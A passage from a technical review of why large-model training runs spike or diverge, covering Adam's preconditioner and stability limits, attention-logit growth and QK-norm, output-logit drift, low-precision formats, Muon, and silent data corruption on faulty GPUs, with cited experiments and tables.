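The damping from ε can end abruptly. With β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.95 and ε = 10⁻⁸, a parameter whose gradient has long been 10⁻¹⁰ moves by 1 percent of the learning rate per step. If the next gradient is 10⁻⁷, the parameter moves by 31 percent of the learning rate on that step.

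Measured gradients in the early layers rose one step before the loss did, which fits this account. But an oversized gradient from any source also appears one step before the loss rises.

The mathematics is weaker than the measurements. One step relies on the claim that a random vector in many dimensions is almost orthogonal to the vector of its signs. But for a gradient with normally distributed entries, the cosine between the two is about 0.8 in any high dimension. The claim holds only if a tiny fraction of the entries accounts for almost all of the gradient's length. The argument also models the curvature of the loss with a random matrix, and it doesn't explain why the loss recovers from some spikes and not others. The team blamed Adam because every large run had used it, and acknowledged that confirming this would take a similar run with a different optimizer.

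### A stability limit that depends on v

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, derive a threshold that a running job can cross. It is easiest to see first for plain gradient descent, which has no running averages. Take the loss ½hθ², where h is the curvature. The gradient is hθ, so a step with learning rate η (the α of Adam's formulas) gives

```
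θ_new = θ − η·h·θ = (1 − ηh)·θ
```

When gradient descent with learning rate η minimizes a quadratic loss with one parameter θ and curvature h, θ moves closer to the minimum at each step if ηh is below 2. If ηh is above 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. The curvature must therefore stay below 2/η. In a model with many parameters, the same limit applies to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction.

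Adam changes the limit in two ways. It divides each parameter's step by √v, which has the same effect as dividing the matching row of the Hessian by √v. It also averages gradients in m, and near the limit this helps. There θ jumps from side to side, the gradient changes sign at every step, and most of it cancels in the average. What remains is a fraction (1 − β1)/(1 + β1) of the current gradient, or 1/19 for β1 = 0.9. Putting the two together gives the preconditioned Hessian, "preconditioning" being the usual word for this kind of rescaling:

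```
Ĥ = (1 − β1)/(1 + β1) · diag(1/(√v̂ + ε)) · H
stable while λ_max(Ĥ) < 2/η
```

Here λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. The formula leaves out a start-up correction that soon approaches 1. The condition treats v as constant over a few steps, which is reasonable when β2 is close to 1.

For a quadratic with curvature 1 and β1 = 0.9, the stability limit on η/√v is 2 × 1.9/0.1 = 38. At the limit, θ jumps to −θ, which takes a step of 2θ. The gradient average m is θ/19, so η/√v must again be 38. Bai and colleagues ran Adam on this function with a range of learning rates, and the loss spiked each time the ratio reached about 38. Plain gradient descent converged smoothly on the same function.

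This function's curvature is constant, so the ratio can reach 38 only if v falls. Near the minimum the gradients are negligible, and each step multiplies v by β2. With β2 = 0.999, √v halves about every 1,390 steps, which doubles η/√v. If η/√v starts at 1, it reaches 38 after a little over five doublings, or about 7,300 steps. The loss can keep falling all that time, without any indication that the limit is getting closer.

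### The five stages of a spike

Bai and colleagues divide the cycle into five stages. The step numbers below come from their run on the quadratic with β2 = 0.99.

1. The loss falls steadily.
2. The gradient shrinks faster than v can follow. √v decays by about 0.5 percent per step, and the preconditioned curvature rises.
3. At step 782 the curvature crosses 2/η. θ begins to overshoot and the gradients grow, but v keeps falling.
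4. At step 845 the gradient is finally large enough to push v up, which lowers the preconditioned curvature.
5. The curvature drops below the limit, the loss falls again, and the cycle can restart.

The third stage causes the damage because the optimizer's steps are most dangerous while the gradients are growing. In Adam's formula, v rises only when the new squared gradient is larger than v, so a gradient that has sunk to a thousandth of √v can grow several hundredfold before v stops falling. In the run above, this growth took 63 steps. At the measured rate of decay, √v fell about 27 percent in that time, which left the curvature about 37 percent above the limit.

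The team proved that this sequence occurs on the one-dimensional quadratic, but only for the case without momentum (β1 = 0). They also proved that common learning-rate decay schedules don't prevent the instability if β2 is close enough to 1. A lower learning rate raises the limit, but v can fall faster than the limit rises.

In a model with many parameters, the loss can keep falling after the largest curvature crosses the limit, because one direction may be unstable while all the others still improve. Bai and colleagues therefore also measure gᵀĤg/‖g‖², the curvature along the gradient g. In a small network that they trained with Adam, the largest curvature passed 2/η at step 179, but the loss didn't spike until step 184, when the curvature along the gradient also passed 2/η.

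### Tests on language models

The same group trained an 8-layer Transformer with about 10 million parameters on synthetic sequences and saw seven spikes. Before each spike, v for the embedding and for the value matrices in the attention layers was multiplied by 0.999003 at each step. This is almost exactly β2, so these weights were receiving practically no gradient. Curvature measured on single batches was too noisy to mark the spikes cleanly, but its minimum over three consecutive steps matched all seven. That minimum includes the step after the one being tested, so it can confirm a spike but not forecast it.

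Their largest test used a 187-million-parameter LLaMA-style model, trained on 100 billion tokens of SlimPajama text. With β2 = 0.999, the loss spiked several times. In the spike they examined, gradients in certain layers shrank first, and the curvature along the gradient then exceeded 2/η. Spikes consistently became rarer at lower β2.

This last result is good evidence, because only β2 changed. It is also slightly puzzling, because a lower β2 makes v decay faster. With β2 = 0.95, √v halves in 27 steps, so the quiet phase that takes 7,300 steps with β2 = 0.999 takes about 140. But v also reacts faster to large gradients, which makes up for this. If a gradient is ten times √v, √v rises by only 5 percent in that step with β2 = 0.999. With β2 = 0.95 it rises 2.4-fold, so the next update is much smaller. Lowering β2 also keeps v closer to the recent gradients, so ordinary batch noise is more likely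 to stop it from falling too far.

Lowering β2 does not always prevent spikes. All of Molybog and colleagues' runs used 0.95, and the 546B model still spiked. The two theories also imply opposite changes to ε. Molybog and colleagues suggest lowering it, perhaps to zero, so that layers with small gradients keep updating. Bai and colleagues raised it to 0.1 at the onset of a spike in a small network, and the spike disappeared, because a large ε limits how much a small v can enlarge a step. Either theory could be right for its own kind of spike, but nobody has tested both on the same large run.

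*COPUS* attributes spikes in language-model training when the batch size increases to a lagging v. The learning rate goes up with the batch size, while v still reflects the old gradients. The timing is suggestive, but the role of v is less clear, because averaging over a larger batch normally makes gradients smaller. The old v would then be too large, which would make steps smaller. The jump in the learning rate may be enough to cause the spikes on its own.

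### Sharper valleys and the edge of stability

A rival explanation is that the shape of the loss causes the instability. Under the lower-loss-as-sharper hypothesis, which Li, Xu and Zhang published in 2025, regions of lower loss are also more sharply curved. As training reduces the loss, the curvature increases until a normal step overshoots. The loss then jumps, the parameters land somewhere flatter, and the descent starts again. Xu also co-wrote the paper with Bai, which argues that geometry alone is not enough to explain the instability.

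The quadratic supports that argument, since its curvature is constant and Adam still spikes on it. A sharpening landscape is therefore not necessary for a spike, though it may be sufficient. In one of Bai and colleagues' experiments, a small network spiked twice under plain gradient descent, which does not use v. In another, a network trained with Adam on images of handwritten digits, the ordinary sharpness stayed below 2/η while the preconditioned sharpness rose above it, which suggests that v was responsible. They accept that both effects probably act together in large models and that nobody has yet separated them.

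Research on the edge of stability suggests that training can stay at the stability limit for a long time without harm. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when gradient descent uses the whole dataset at every step, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and stays near that value while the loss continues to fall. They later found similar behavior in Adam's preconditioned sharpness.

*Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Fong and Yang, 2026) argues that feedback through v keeps the optimizer near its stability limit. When the preconditioned curvature exceeds the limit, gradients grow, which raises v and lowers the curvature. Below the limit, gradients shrink, v decays and the curvature rises again. Bai and colleagues describe the same loop, but here it is stabilizing. The two accounts are compatible if the outcome depends on how far the gradient has fallen below √v when the curvature crosses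 the limit. If the gradient is close to √v, v responds at once and the parameters only oscillate. If it is much smaller, v takes many steps to respond and the loss spikes.

Fong and Yang also conclude that the largest curvature is a poor warning sign of instability. In a small image classifier trained with a high learning rate, it settled at 5.07 on a scale where the stability limit is 2, while the curvature along the (preconditioned) gradient stayed just below the limit, at 1.97.

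They also trained GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) on 64 fixed text sequences. The table gives median curvatures on the full set over steps 4,000 to 8,000, with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999. The limit is again 2.

| Share of the sequences used per step | Curvature along the gradient | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| Half | 0.94 | 1.43 |
| A quarter | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| An eighth | 0.18 | 0.48 |

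With random batches and momentum, training ran well below the stability limit. Real pre-training always uses random batches, so crossing the limit may be unusual there. But its batches are far larger than a few dozen sequences, and the theory does not yet cover random batches, so we can't tell from this table how close a large run is to the limit.

The effect of batch size on stability is unsettled. Molybog and colleagues expect larger batches to cause more instability because they make successive gradients more alike. But the chemistry models in the previous section spiked sooner with smaller batches, and Chen and colleagues found in preliminary tests that smaller batches made late-training divergences happen sooner.

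### Drift in the output layer

Chen and colleagues study a different route to instability, which also starts with Adam's division by √v. A model's last layer gives each token in the vocabulary a score (a logit), and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The gradients on the scores always sum to zero over the vocabulary, because raising the probability of one token lowers the probabilities of the others. After Adam divides each gradient by its own √v, the sum is no longer zero. For example, steady gradients of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3 for three tokens become 1, 1 and −1, which sum to 1, so the average score drifts step after step.

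The drift matters in bf16 because the format rounds large numbers more coarsely. Around 40, neighboring bf16 values are 0.25 apart, so two scores that differ by 0.1 can become identical. In exact arithmetic the drift would have no effect, since adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Chen and colleagues found that this rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before a run diverged, and that computing the last layer in fp32 kept the runs stable for as long as they trained them. Their models used β2 = 0.95, which should protect against a lagging v.

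A run can diverge because of its number format even when every rounding and every line of code is correct. An engineer would normally check the number format as a possible software problem, but a run that becomes stable after a switch to fp32 may have had no bug.

### Other optimizers

Loss spikes also occur with Muon, which has no v. DeepSeek's largest model spiked although Muon trained most of its weights, and *EnergyCal* (2026) proposes a remedy for spikes in Muon-type optimizers on sparse mixture-of-experts models. Muon takes the momentum of a whole weight matrix and makes its singular values (the strengths of its independent directions) roughly equal, so weak directions get about as large a step as strong ones. Muon recomputes this rescaling at each step, so it cannot go stale the way v does. But a direction with hardly any signal still gets a full-sized step, which could be a separate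 problem.

Nobody knows where Muon's stability limit lies. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, using all the training images at every step. The preconditioned sharpness went above the limit expected from the theory for Adam, but training did not diverge. The paper suggests that Muon's updates may be poorly aligned with the sharpest directions, but does not test this.

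There may be no single learning rate above which training becomes unstable. Zaika and Shumaylov (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability*, prove that the clean threshold breaks down, even on quadratics, when gradient descent measures the size of a step with a non-Euclidean norm. In one two-dimensional example, learning rates between 4/3 and 2 converge from some starting directions and diverge from others. Muon also uses a non-Euclidean norm, but one not smooth enough for their theorems to apply directly. If something similar holds for Muon, the same learning rate could be safe in one state of the model and unsafe in another.

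For very large models, evidence is lacking as much as theory. Measuring curvature requires extra passes through the model, and Bai and colleagues consider their method to need too much computation for models much beyond 200 million parameters. The 546B run is more than two thousand times larger, and it has layer-by-layer gradient norms but no curvature measurements. The best-tested mechanism therefore comes from small models, and the explanation for the best observations of a giant run is less secure.

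### Where the warning signs appear

In most of these theories, the early signs appear in a few layers and barely show in a plot of the global loss or gradient norm. Suppose a model's gradient norm is 1 and one layer's is 0.001. If that layer's gradient grows a hundredfold, the global norm rises only to about 1.005. Clipping at the usual limits would not catch the change either. This may partly explain why the global gradient norm gave *K2-Horizon*'s team so little warning.

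The ratio of a layer's gradient to its √v is more useful. A ratio far below 1 means that v will be slow to react if gradients return. A layer is getting almost no gradient if its √v shrinks by the same factor at every step (0.9995 for β2 = 0.999, or 0.975 for β2 = 0.95). These checks don't need the Hessian, but they do need per-layer logging, which under ZeRO means adding up shares of v from many ranks. Engineers can also look for the decay afterward in the v of saved checkpoints. With β2 = 0.999 the decay may stretch over several checkpoints, but with 0.95 it can start and end between two.

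These signs do not rule out a software bug. If a framework bug dropped the gradient of one layer, that layer's v would decay at the same rate. If the gradient then came back, because the bug was intermittent or someone restarted the job with different settings, Adam would take oversized steps for the reasons Bai and colleagues give, but the bug would be the original cause. Comparing the layer's gradient with a trusted computation on the same weights and data would show whether a bug was responsible, which the curves alone would not.

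It is easier to rule out the batch as the sole cause. The models in *K2-Horizon* spiked differently on identical batches, and *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) reports that runs with the same data order and different initial weights share their ordinary ups and downs but can spike at different steps. At full scale, a rerun from different initial weights takes as much compute as the original, so in practice this is a test for smaller models.

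## Small-model experiments that reproduce the instability

Teams can rarely afford to repeat a large run with one setting changed, so researchers look for small models that fail in the same way. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) found that a high learning rate is often enough to make small models fail this way. They trained GPT-2-style Transformers with 2.4 million to 4.8 billion parameters, usually for 100,000 steps, at peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. For comparison, BLOOM's peak was 0.00006.

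To compare models they defined learning-rate sensitivity, the average loss a model gives up when its learning rate is not the best one:

```
sensitivity = average over η of [ min(loss(η), loss_0) − loss_best ]
```

η takes seven values from 0.0003 to 0.3, loss(η) is the final validation loss, loss_0 is the loss before training, and loss_best is the lowest of the seven results. The cap at loss_0 keeps one diverged run from dominating the average. With the group's vocabulary of 32,101 tokens, an untrained model has a loss of about 10.4. If the best loss is 3.0, and two of the seven runs diverge while the other five match the best, the sensitivity is 2 × 7.4 / 7, or about 2.1. A model that learned nothing at any learning rate would score zero, so the sensitivity means little without the loss curves.

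### Attention-logit growth

An attention layer gives each position in the text a query vector q and a key vector k. The score of one position for another, called the attention logit, is q·k/√d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the layer uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values. Several heads do this in parallel, each with its own queries and keys.

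Queries and keys are both products of the input and a weight matrix. If the weights in both matrices double, the logits quadruple, whereas doubling the weights of an ordinary layer only doubles its output. Wortsman and colleagues suspect that this is why attention logits are the first to grow too large. Their measurements showed that the logits grew because the query and key vectors became longer, not because they pointed in more similar directions.

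Large logits make attention put nearly all its weight on one position. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying those logits by ten raises the first weight to 0.99995 and reduces the slope of the softmax at that position about 5,000-fold. The head then copies a single position and receives almost no gradient that could correct it. However, this saturation does not start the growth, because the logits still blew up when Wortsman and colleagues replaced the softmax with a different function.

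Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, add a reason why the growth can end in divergence. To a first approximation, one training step changes the logits by

```
ΔL ≈ (Q·ΔKᵀ + ΔQ·Kᵀ) / √d
```

where Q and K hold the queries and keys, and ΔQ and ΔK are their changes. Adam and Muon move the weights by a roughly fixed amount per step. If the queries are ten times larger, the same change in the keys therefore moves the logits ten times as far. The learning rate has not changed, but the steps that matter have grown.

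The experiments trained models of about 1 billion parameters with Muon. At a learning rate of 0.03, lowering the rate for the query and key weights alone was enough to stabilize training. At 0.0003, every remedy tested performed about equally well, probably because training was already stable. The runs lasted only 5,000 steps and used one architecture.

The usual remedy is query-key normalization (QK-norm), which rescales every query and key to a fixed length before the layer multiplies them. If that length is √d, no logit can exceed √d, or 8 for a head with 64 entries, unless the layer applies a further scale factor. Dehghani and colleagues introduced it earlier in 2023 for a vision model with 22 billion parameters. In Wortsman and colleagues' tests, it let a model with 1.2 billion parameters train at a learning rate of 0.3. Without it, the learning rate at which training diverged fell as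 the models grew. QK-norm widened the range of safe learning rates, but sensitivity to the learning rate still rose with model size.

The group also predicted a failure. They recorded the largest attention logit in the first layer at step 2,000 and noticed that every run with a value above 10,000 diverged. They fitted a curve to the smaller models and predicted that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would exceed 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained it, it diverged, with a largest logit close to the predicted value. In a separate test, they forced large logits on a 10-million-parameter model. Its loss worsened at around 1,000, and at 10,000 it did worse than a model with no attention.

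The size of the weights predicts divergence less well than the logits do. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) reports that the product of the query and key matrices grew to a scale of 140 in one run of an image-generating Transformer and 457 in another, and neither run diverged. None of 41 runs with QK-norm diverged either, even with settings that had failed without it.

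### Drift in the output logits, and a constant that is too large

The output layer can also become unstable. When Wortsman and colleagues trained a 2.4-million-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.1, its output scores became very negative toward the end of training. The ordinary loss does not prevent this, because shifting all the scores equally does not change the probabilities.

The remedy is z-loss, which the PaLM team had used. It adds a penalty of 0.0001 × (log Z)², where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the output scores. Subtracting 40 from every score lowers log Z by 40, so if log Z starts at 0, the penalty rises to 0.16. Without weight decay, the drift appeared in models of every size, and z-loss stopped it. Weight decay also stopped it in the larger models. The drift comes late in training, so it is easy to miss in a short test.

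Wortsman and colleagues then looked for problems that nobody had yet reported. The typical gradient in a layer shrank as the model and the learning rate grew. At 4.8 billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.3, it fell to about 10⁻⁸, the usual ε in Adam's denominator, and updates became too small. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss, and raising it to 10⁻⁶ made the run diverge. Molybog and colleagues' advice to lower ε was right, at least for this problem.

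### A bound on the gradient norm

All of this concerns slow divergence. Wortsman and colleagues deliberately left out fast spikes. *Spike No More* (Takase, Kiyono and colleagues, 2023) studied spikes by examining how large the gradient can become during backpropagation.

Each Transformer layer has two sub-layers, attention and a feed-forward network. Each sub-layer adds its output to its input, and the unmodified input that passes around it is the shortcut. In the backward pass, every sub-layer multiplies the gradient by some factor, so the gradient at the first layer can be no larger than the gradient at the last layer times the product of the largest possible factors. For the feed-forward network, Takase and colleagues derive

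```
factor ≤ 1 + (σ1·σ2 / σx) · (√d + √d_ffn)²
```

where σ1 and σ2 are the standard deviations of the entries in its two weight matrices, σx is that of the shortcut, d is the width of the model and d_ffn the inner width of the feed-forward network. The 1 comes from the shortcut, which passes the gradient on unchanged. The division by σx comes from layer normalization, which scales its input to a standard size and so amplifies small inputs. The bound for attention has the same form.

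The factor stays near 1 if the sub-layer weights start small and the shortcut is large, which means embeddings with a standard deviation close to 1. The usual initialization, which Megatron-LM also uses, makes the sub-layer weights small enough but the embeddings too small. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model with d = 2,304, d_ffn = 9,216 and 24 layers, it gives σ1 = 0.0132, σ2 = 0.0019 and embeddings with a standard deviation of 0.0132. The factor in the first layer can then reach about 40, compared with at most 1.5 when the embeddings have a standard deviation of 1. Under the usual initialization, the bound is 27 for the 350-million-parameter model and 47 for the 13-billion-parameter one, so it loosens as models grow.

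The group tested the conditions at 350 million and 1.7 billion parameters with a learning rate of 0.0005:

| Set-up | Small sub-layers | Large shortcut | Spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier initialization (larger starting weights) | No | No | Most frequent |
| Xavier, embeddings multiplied by √d | No | Yes | Fewer |
| Usual initialization | Yes | No | Yes |
| Usual, embedding gradient cut to a tenth | Yes | No | Yes |
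| Usual, layer normalization on embeddings | Yes | Yes | None |
| Usual, embeddings multiplied by √d | Yes | Yes | None |

With the usual initialization, the 1.7-billion-parameter model spiked more than the smaller one. At 13 billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.0003, the loss of the model with the usual initialization began to rise after about 10,000 steps and training failed, while the model with scaled embeddings trained normally. At a learning rate of 0.0001, both trained equally well.

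Two rows of the table are fixes used in real training runs. The GLM-130B team shrank the embedding gradient, and BLOOM's stable run normalized the embeddings, among other changes. Takase and colleagues show that this normalization alone can stop spikes, so it plausibly contributed to BLOOM's stability.

The experiments are more convincing than the theory behind them. The theory gives an upper bound on gradients at the start of training, when the weights are normally distributed, but some failures came thousands of steps later. Actual gradients may also stay far below the bound. Adam cancels any constant factor in the gradient, so a large gradient does harm mainly when it appears suddenly. Takase and colleagues assume that this sudden growth causes the loss spike. They doubt that their two conditions remove the instability completely and recommend adding z-loss.

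The instability also depended on sequence length. With the total number of tokens per step held constant, the 350-million-parameter model spiked with sequences of 1,024 and 2,048 tokens but not with shorter ones, so a test using only short sequences would have missed the problem.

### Learned gains that undo the normalization

QK-norm usually includes learned gains, which multiply the normalized queries and keys so that training can still adjust how sharp the attention is. The logits are then bounded only if the gains are, and training recipes often exempt gains from weight decay.

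*NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik et al., 2026) reports this instability in models that predict entries in tables, the largest of which has 214 million parameters. The paper compares two development runs in bf16. In the run without QK-norm, the attention scales grew, and then the gradient norm and the loss jumped. The other run used QK-norm with learned gains and an additional learned scale on the queries. The gains and the scale kept growing in the first layer of the main Transformer, but the loss stayed almost flat, so monitoring the loss alone would not have revealed the problem. The gradient norm rose only later.

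The team removed the gains and kept one learned scale per head, with weight decay to keep it small. They suspect a feedback loop. If a head averages 100 unrelated value vectors of length 1, the result has length about 0.1, but if it attends to only one, the result has length 1. Sharper attention therefore makes the layer's output larger, and if that lowers the loss, training sharpens attention further. Normalizing the output of attention also stabilized the runs, as expected under this explanation, but it reduced accuracy.

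The number format also affected the results. When the team used bf16 for the regression models, the average learned scale in that first layer grew to about 30 times its fp16 value, and predictions got worse. But in later stages of training, with lower learning rates and longer tables, bf16 mostly gave better regression models than fp16. An engineer who read only "unstable in bf16" in a fault report would suspect the format, even though it was harmless in the later stages.

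Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, found the same weakness in language models. They adapted Megatron-LM to run all the matrix multiplications inside the Transformer layers in FP8, including those in attention. Every existing architecture they tried diverged within 20 billion tokens, including two with QK-norm. They traced the divergence in one of them to exploding gains. Weight decay on the gains delayed the divergence. Freezing the gains kept training stable until the learning rate began to fall, at around 42 billion tokens, and then the model diverged. Adding normalization after each sub-layer let the run finish.

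In one failed run, the kurtosis of the queries, keys and values left its usual trend at about 3 billion tokens, before the gradient norm began to spike at 12 billion and the loss diverged at around 15 billion. Kurtosis measures how far a few extreme entries stand out from the rest.

### Muon and mixture-of-experts models

With Muon, training stability can depend on how QK-norm groups the heads. OLMo 3 normalizes the queries of all heads together, as one long vector. With 32 heads of 64 entries, a single head could in principle hold all of the vector's length, and its logits could reach 256, compared with at most 8 under separate normalization. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP team, 2026) used this design with Muon, and a few heads came to dominate, their logits kept growing and the gradient norm spiked. Normalizing each head separately, with all other settings unchanged, stopped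 this. Wortsman and colleagues had tried both versions with AdamW in 2023 and found only a slight advantage for separate normalization. The Intern-NCP team attributes this difference to Muon updating the whole matrix at once, which couples the heads. That explanation fits their comparison, but they did not test it separately.

Low precision and mixture-of-experts layers add failures that a small dense model cannot show. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), on a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters, lists three:

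- Part of Muon's own calculation is sensitive to rounding, which caused brief loss spikes and occasional numerical blow-ups.
- Some experts stopped contributing ("dead experts") while the statistics of the routing network looked healthy.
- Activations blew up in just a few experts.

With per-expert monitoring and fixes, the final run had a single spike.

QK-norm can also help for reasons unrelated to runaway logits. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that in early experiments for the Ling 2.0 models, the layer that computes queries, keys and values produced extreme outliers that grew with depth and caused large FP8 rounding errors. QK-norm reduced the outliers, and precision errors fell in every FP8 part of the network. So when a run recovers after a team adds QK-norm, as Marin's did, the cause of the instability may have been attention-logit growth, rounding or something else that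 made the activations too large.

### What a small model leaves untested

These experiments show that the instabilities can occur without large scale or a bug. Wortsman and colleagues used JAX on TPUs, Takase and colleagues used Megatron-LM, and both groups could turn an instability on or off by changing a single setting. It is unlikely that bugs in both code bases would respond to exactly the setting that the theory predicts would matter.

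These small-model experiments do not show which cause acted in a particular large run, because a bug can produce the same conditions. If a script gave the embeddings the wrong initial scale, or left out weight decay on a gain, the model would become unstable by the mechanisms above, and the same remedies would help. To identify attention-logit growth in a large run, a team needs the logits from before the failure.

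A small model that trains well is also weak evidence that the large one will. In Wortsman and colleagues' tests, larger models diverged at lower learning rates, so a rate that is safe at 100 million parameters may be unsafe at 100 billion. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found no runaway logits in a 160-million-parameter model that used Muon and QK-norm, and it limits the conclusion to that size and normalization. The chemistry models in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* spiked when the team trained them on a large dataset with larger batches and more steps. More weight decay only delayed the spikes, so it could have looked like a fix in a shorter trial.

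Larger models do not always diverge sooner. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that, in FP8, Llama-style models with 390 million, 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters diverged after 0.7, 1.1 and 6.6 billion tokens. Counted in steps, they diverged after about 1,300, 1,000 and 3,100, so the 1.5-billion-parameter model failed before the smallest one. The larger models also had lower learning rates and bigger batches, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of the settings.

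Some failures take longer to appear than any practical test can run. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a family of open multilingual models, reports switching the 8-billion-parameter model to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens. Training ran 26 percent faster, and the loss rose by only about 0.01. After 300 billion more tokens of stable training, the loss rose much further, and the developers rolled back and gave up FP8 for the main run. In the image-generation experiments, the runs without QK-norm that diverged did so after more than 450,000 steps, when the learning rate was already falling. One AdamW configuration failed with one random seed, at step 486,600.

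A small-model experiment may also not run the code suspected of causing the instability. A 160-million-parameter model fits on one GPU, so it doesn't need tensor parallelism, pipeline parallelism or ZeRO. Even if it trains well on one GPU, the code that splits a larger model across GPUs could still have bugs.

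## Experiments with faulty hardware

The small-model experiments presumably ran on working hardware. A defective chip can produce the same symptoms through silent data corruption (SDC), in which it returns wrong results without raising an error. GPU memory has error-correcting codes, extra bits that usually let it repair one flipped bit in a stored word and detect two, but these codes protect only stored data. If a multiplier returns a wrong product, the memory stores it as a valid number.

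### How often it happens

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption (SDC) during 54 days of pre-training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one SDC event every week or two while training Gemini. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that ByteDance ran inside its own training jobs, and reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, which is consistent with Google's estimate.

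Llama 3's training run had six interruptions on 16,000 GPUs, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, a little over half ByteDance's rate. Meta counted only faults that stopped the job, whereas only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure such as a NaN loss. ByteDance's count may also be too low, because its detector checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications.

Testing chips before use does not solve the problem, since many become faulty later. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests before deployment caught only a quarter of ByteDance's SDC cases, while 40 percent appeared after about a year of use.

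### Faulty and healthy nodes side by side

Ma and colleagues worked with 15 nodes (servers with several AI accelerators each) that had failed a cloud provider's tests. One test is a short language-model training run, whose results the provider compares with known correct values. Some of the nodes passed at first and began to fail only after customers had trained models on them.

The team paired each faulty node with a healthy one and trained the same model on each at the same time. XLA, a compiler that fixes the order of instructions, made the runs deterministic, and all the healthy nodes gave identical results. Any difference within a pair therefore came from the faulty hardware.

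They compared the nodes at three levels:

- **Single computations.** They checked the output of every attention and feed-forward module, then overwrote the faulty node's values with the correct ones so that errors could not spread.
- **Single training steps.** They let errors build up within a step, compared the gradients, and overwrote the weights after each update.
- **Whole training runs.** They corrected nothing.

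The table shows six of the 15 nodes. The middle column gives the share of wrong values in the forward pass of attention. The last column gives the length of the gradient error at the worst step, relative to the length of the correct gradient.

| Node | Wrong values in attention | Worst gradient error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 in 35 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 210 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1 in 65,000 | 3.7% |
| 14 | 1 in 15 billion | 3.7% |
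| 2 | None | 0.2% |
| 3 | None | Practically zero |

The errors came in bursts, with long error-free stretches in between. In the worst case on Node 9, errors in the backward pass were more than a trillion times as large as the correct values.

The error rate in attention is a poor guide to the gradient error. One reason is that measuring it requires constant comparing and overwriting, which slows the accelerators, and a less busy chip makes fewer errors. Node 14 rarely showed errors in the module test, but its gradients were wrong at every step when the team compared only once per step.

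An error of 5.1 percent can turn the gradient by at most about three degrees, but it can have a much larger effect on individual parameters because Adam rescales each one separately. If an entry that is normally 0.000001 becomes 0.001 in a gradient of length 1, the gradient changes by only 0.1 percent, but Adam (with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.99, as in these runs) moves that parameter by about a full learning rate in a direction set by the error.

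In 2,500 steps of uncorrected pre-training, the loss on the faulty nodes nearly matched the loss on the healthy ones, while the weights drifted steadily apart. Node 13 produced no errors for 450 steps and then began to drift quickly. Most nodes drifted at a similar speed, although their error rates differed by many orders of magnitude. Ma and colleagues concluded that the errors merely push training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss then determines how fast the paths separate. Adding numbers in a different order could start the same kind of drift, so a gap between the weights of two runs is evidence of faulty hardware only if both runs are deterministic.

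Fine-tuning Mistral 7B, an open language model, on six question-answering tasks produced loss spikes on some faulty nodes. On CosmosQA, the loss on Nodes 4 and 7 spiked and recovered, and the final models were about as accurate as the healthy node's model. On Node 6, the loss spiked near the end of training, and the finished model got every test question wrong. On OpenbookQA, every faulty node had the same loss curve as the healthy node. Apart from the Node 6 CosmosQA model, the models from faulty nodes disagreed with the healthy node's model no more than a model trained with a different shuffle of the data did.

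The team saw no spikes in pre-training. They suggest that the runs may have been too short or the models too small. Each run also used only one node, so the experiment does not show how an error spreads through a large job.

### When a faulty node makes the loss spike

Three of the four researchers then produced the missing spikes by making pre-training less stable. In *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025) used 12 faulty nodes and varied the learning rate and Adam's β2. They counted a node as worse if its final loss was more than 0.5 percent above that of a healthy node with the same settings.

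| Learning rate | β2 | Worst final loss, relative to healthy node | Nodes that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | +0.17% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | +0.32% | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | Diverged | 5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.99 | +0.27% | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | +3.08% | 6 |

Training on the healthy node also spiked more at higher β2 settings, and the faulty hardware made the instability worse. Pei and colleagues think a high β2 leads training into more sharply curved regions of the loss, where small errors do more harm.

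Adam's formula suggests a further reason. If one wrong gradient is far larger than all the others, it moves its parameter by (1 − β1)/√(1 − β2) times the learning rate in that step. With β1 = 0.9, this factor is 0.45 for β2 = 0.95 and 3.2 for β2 = 0.999. Momentum then keeps the parameter moving, for a total of about 6 times the learning rate with β2 = 0.95 and 32 times with β2 = 0.999.

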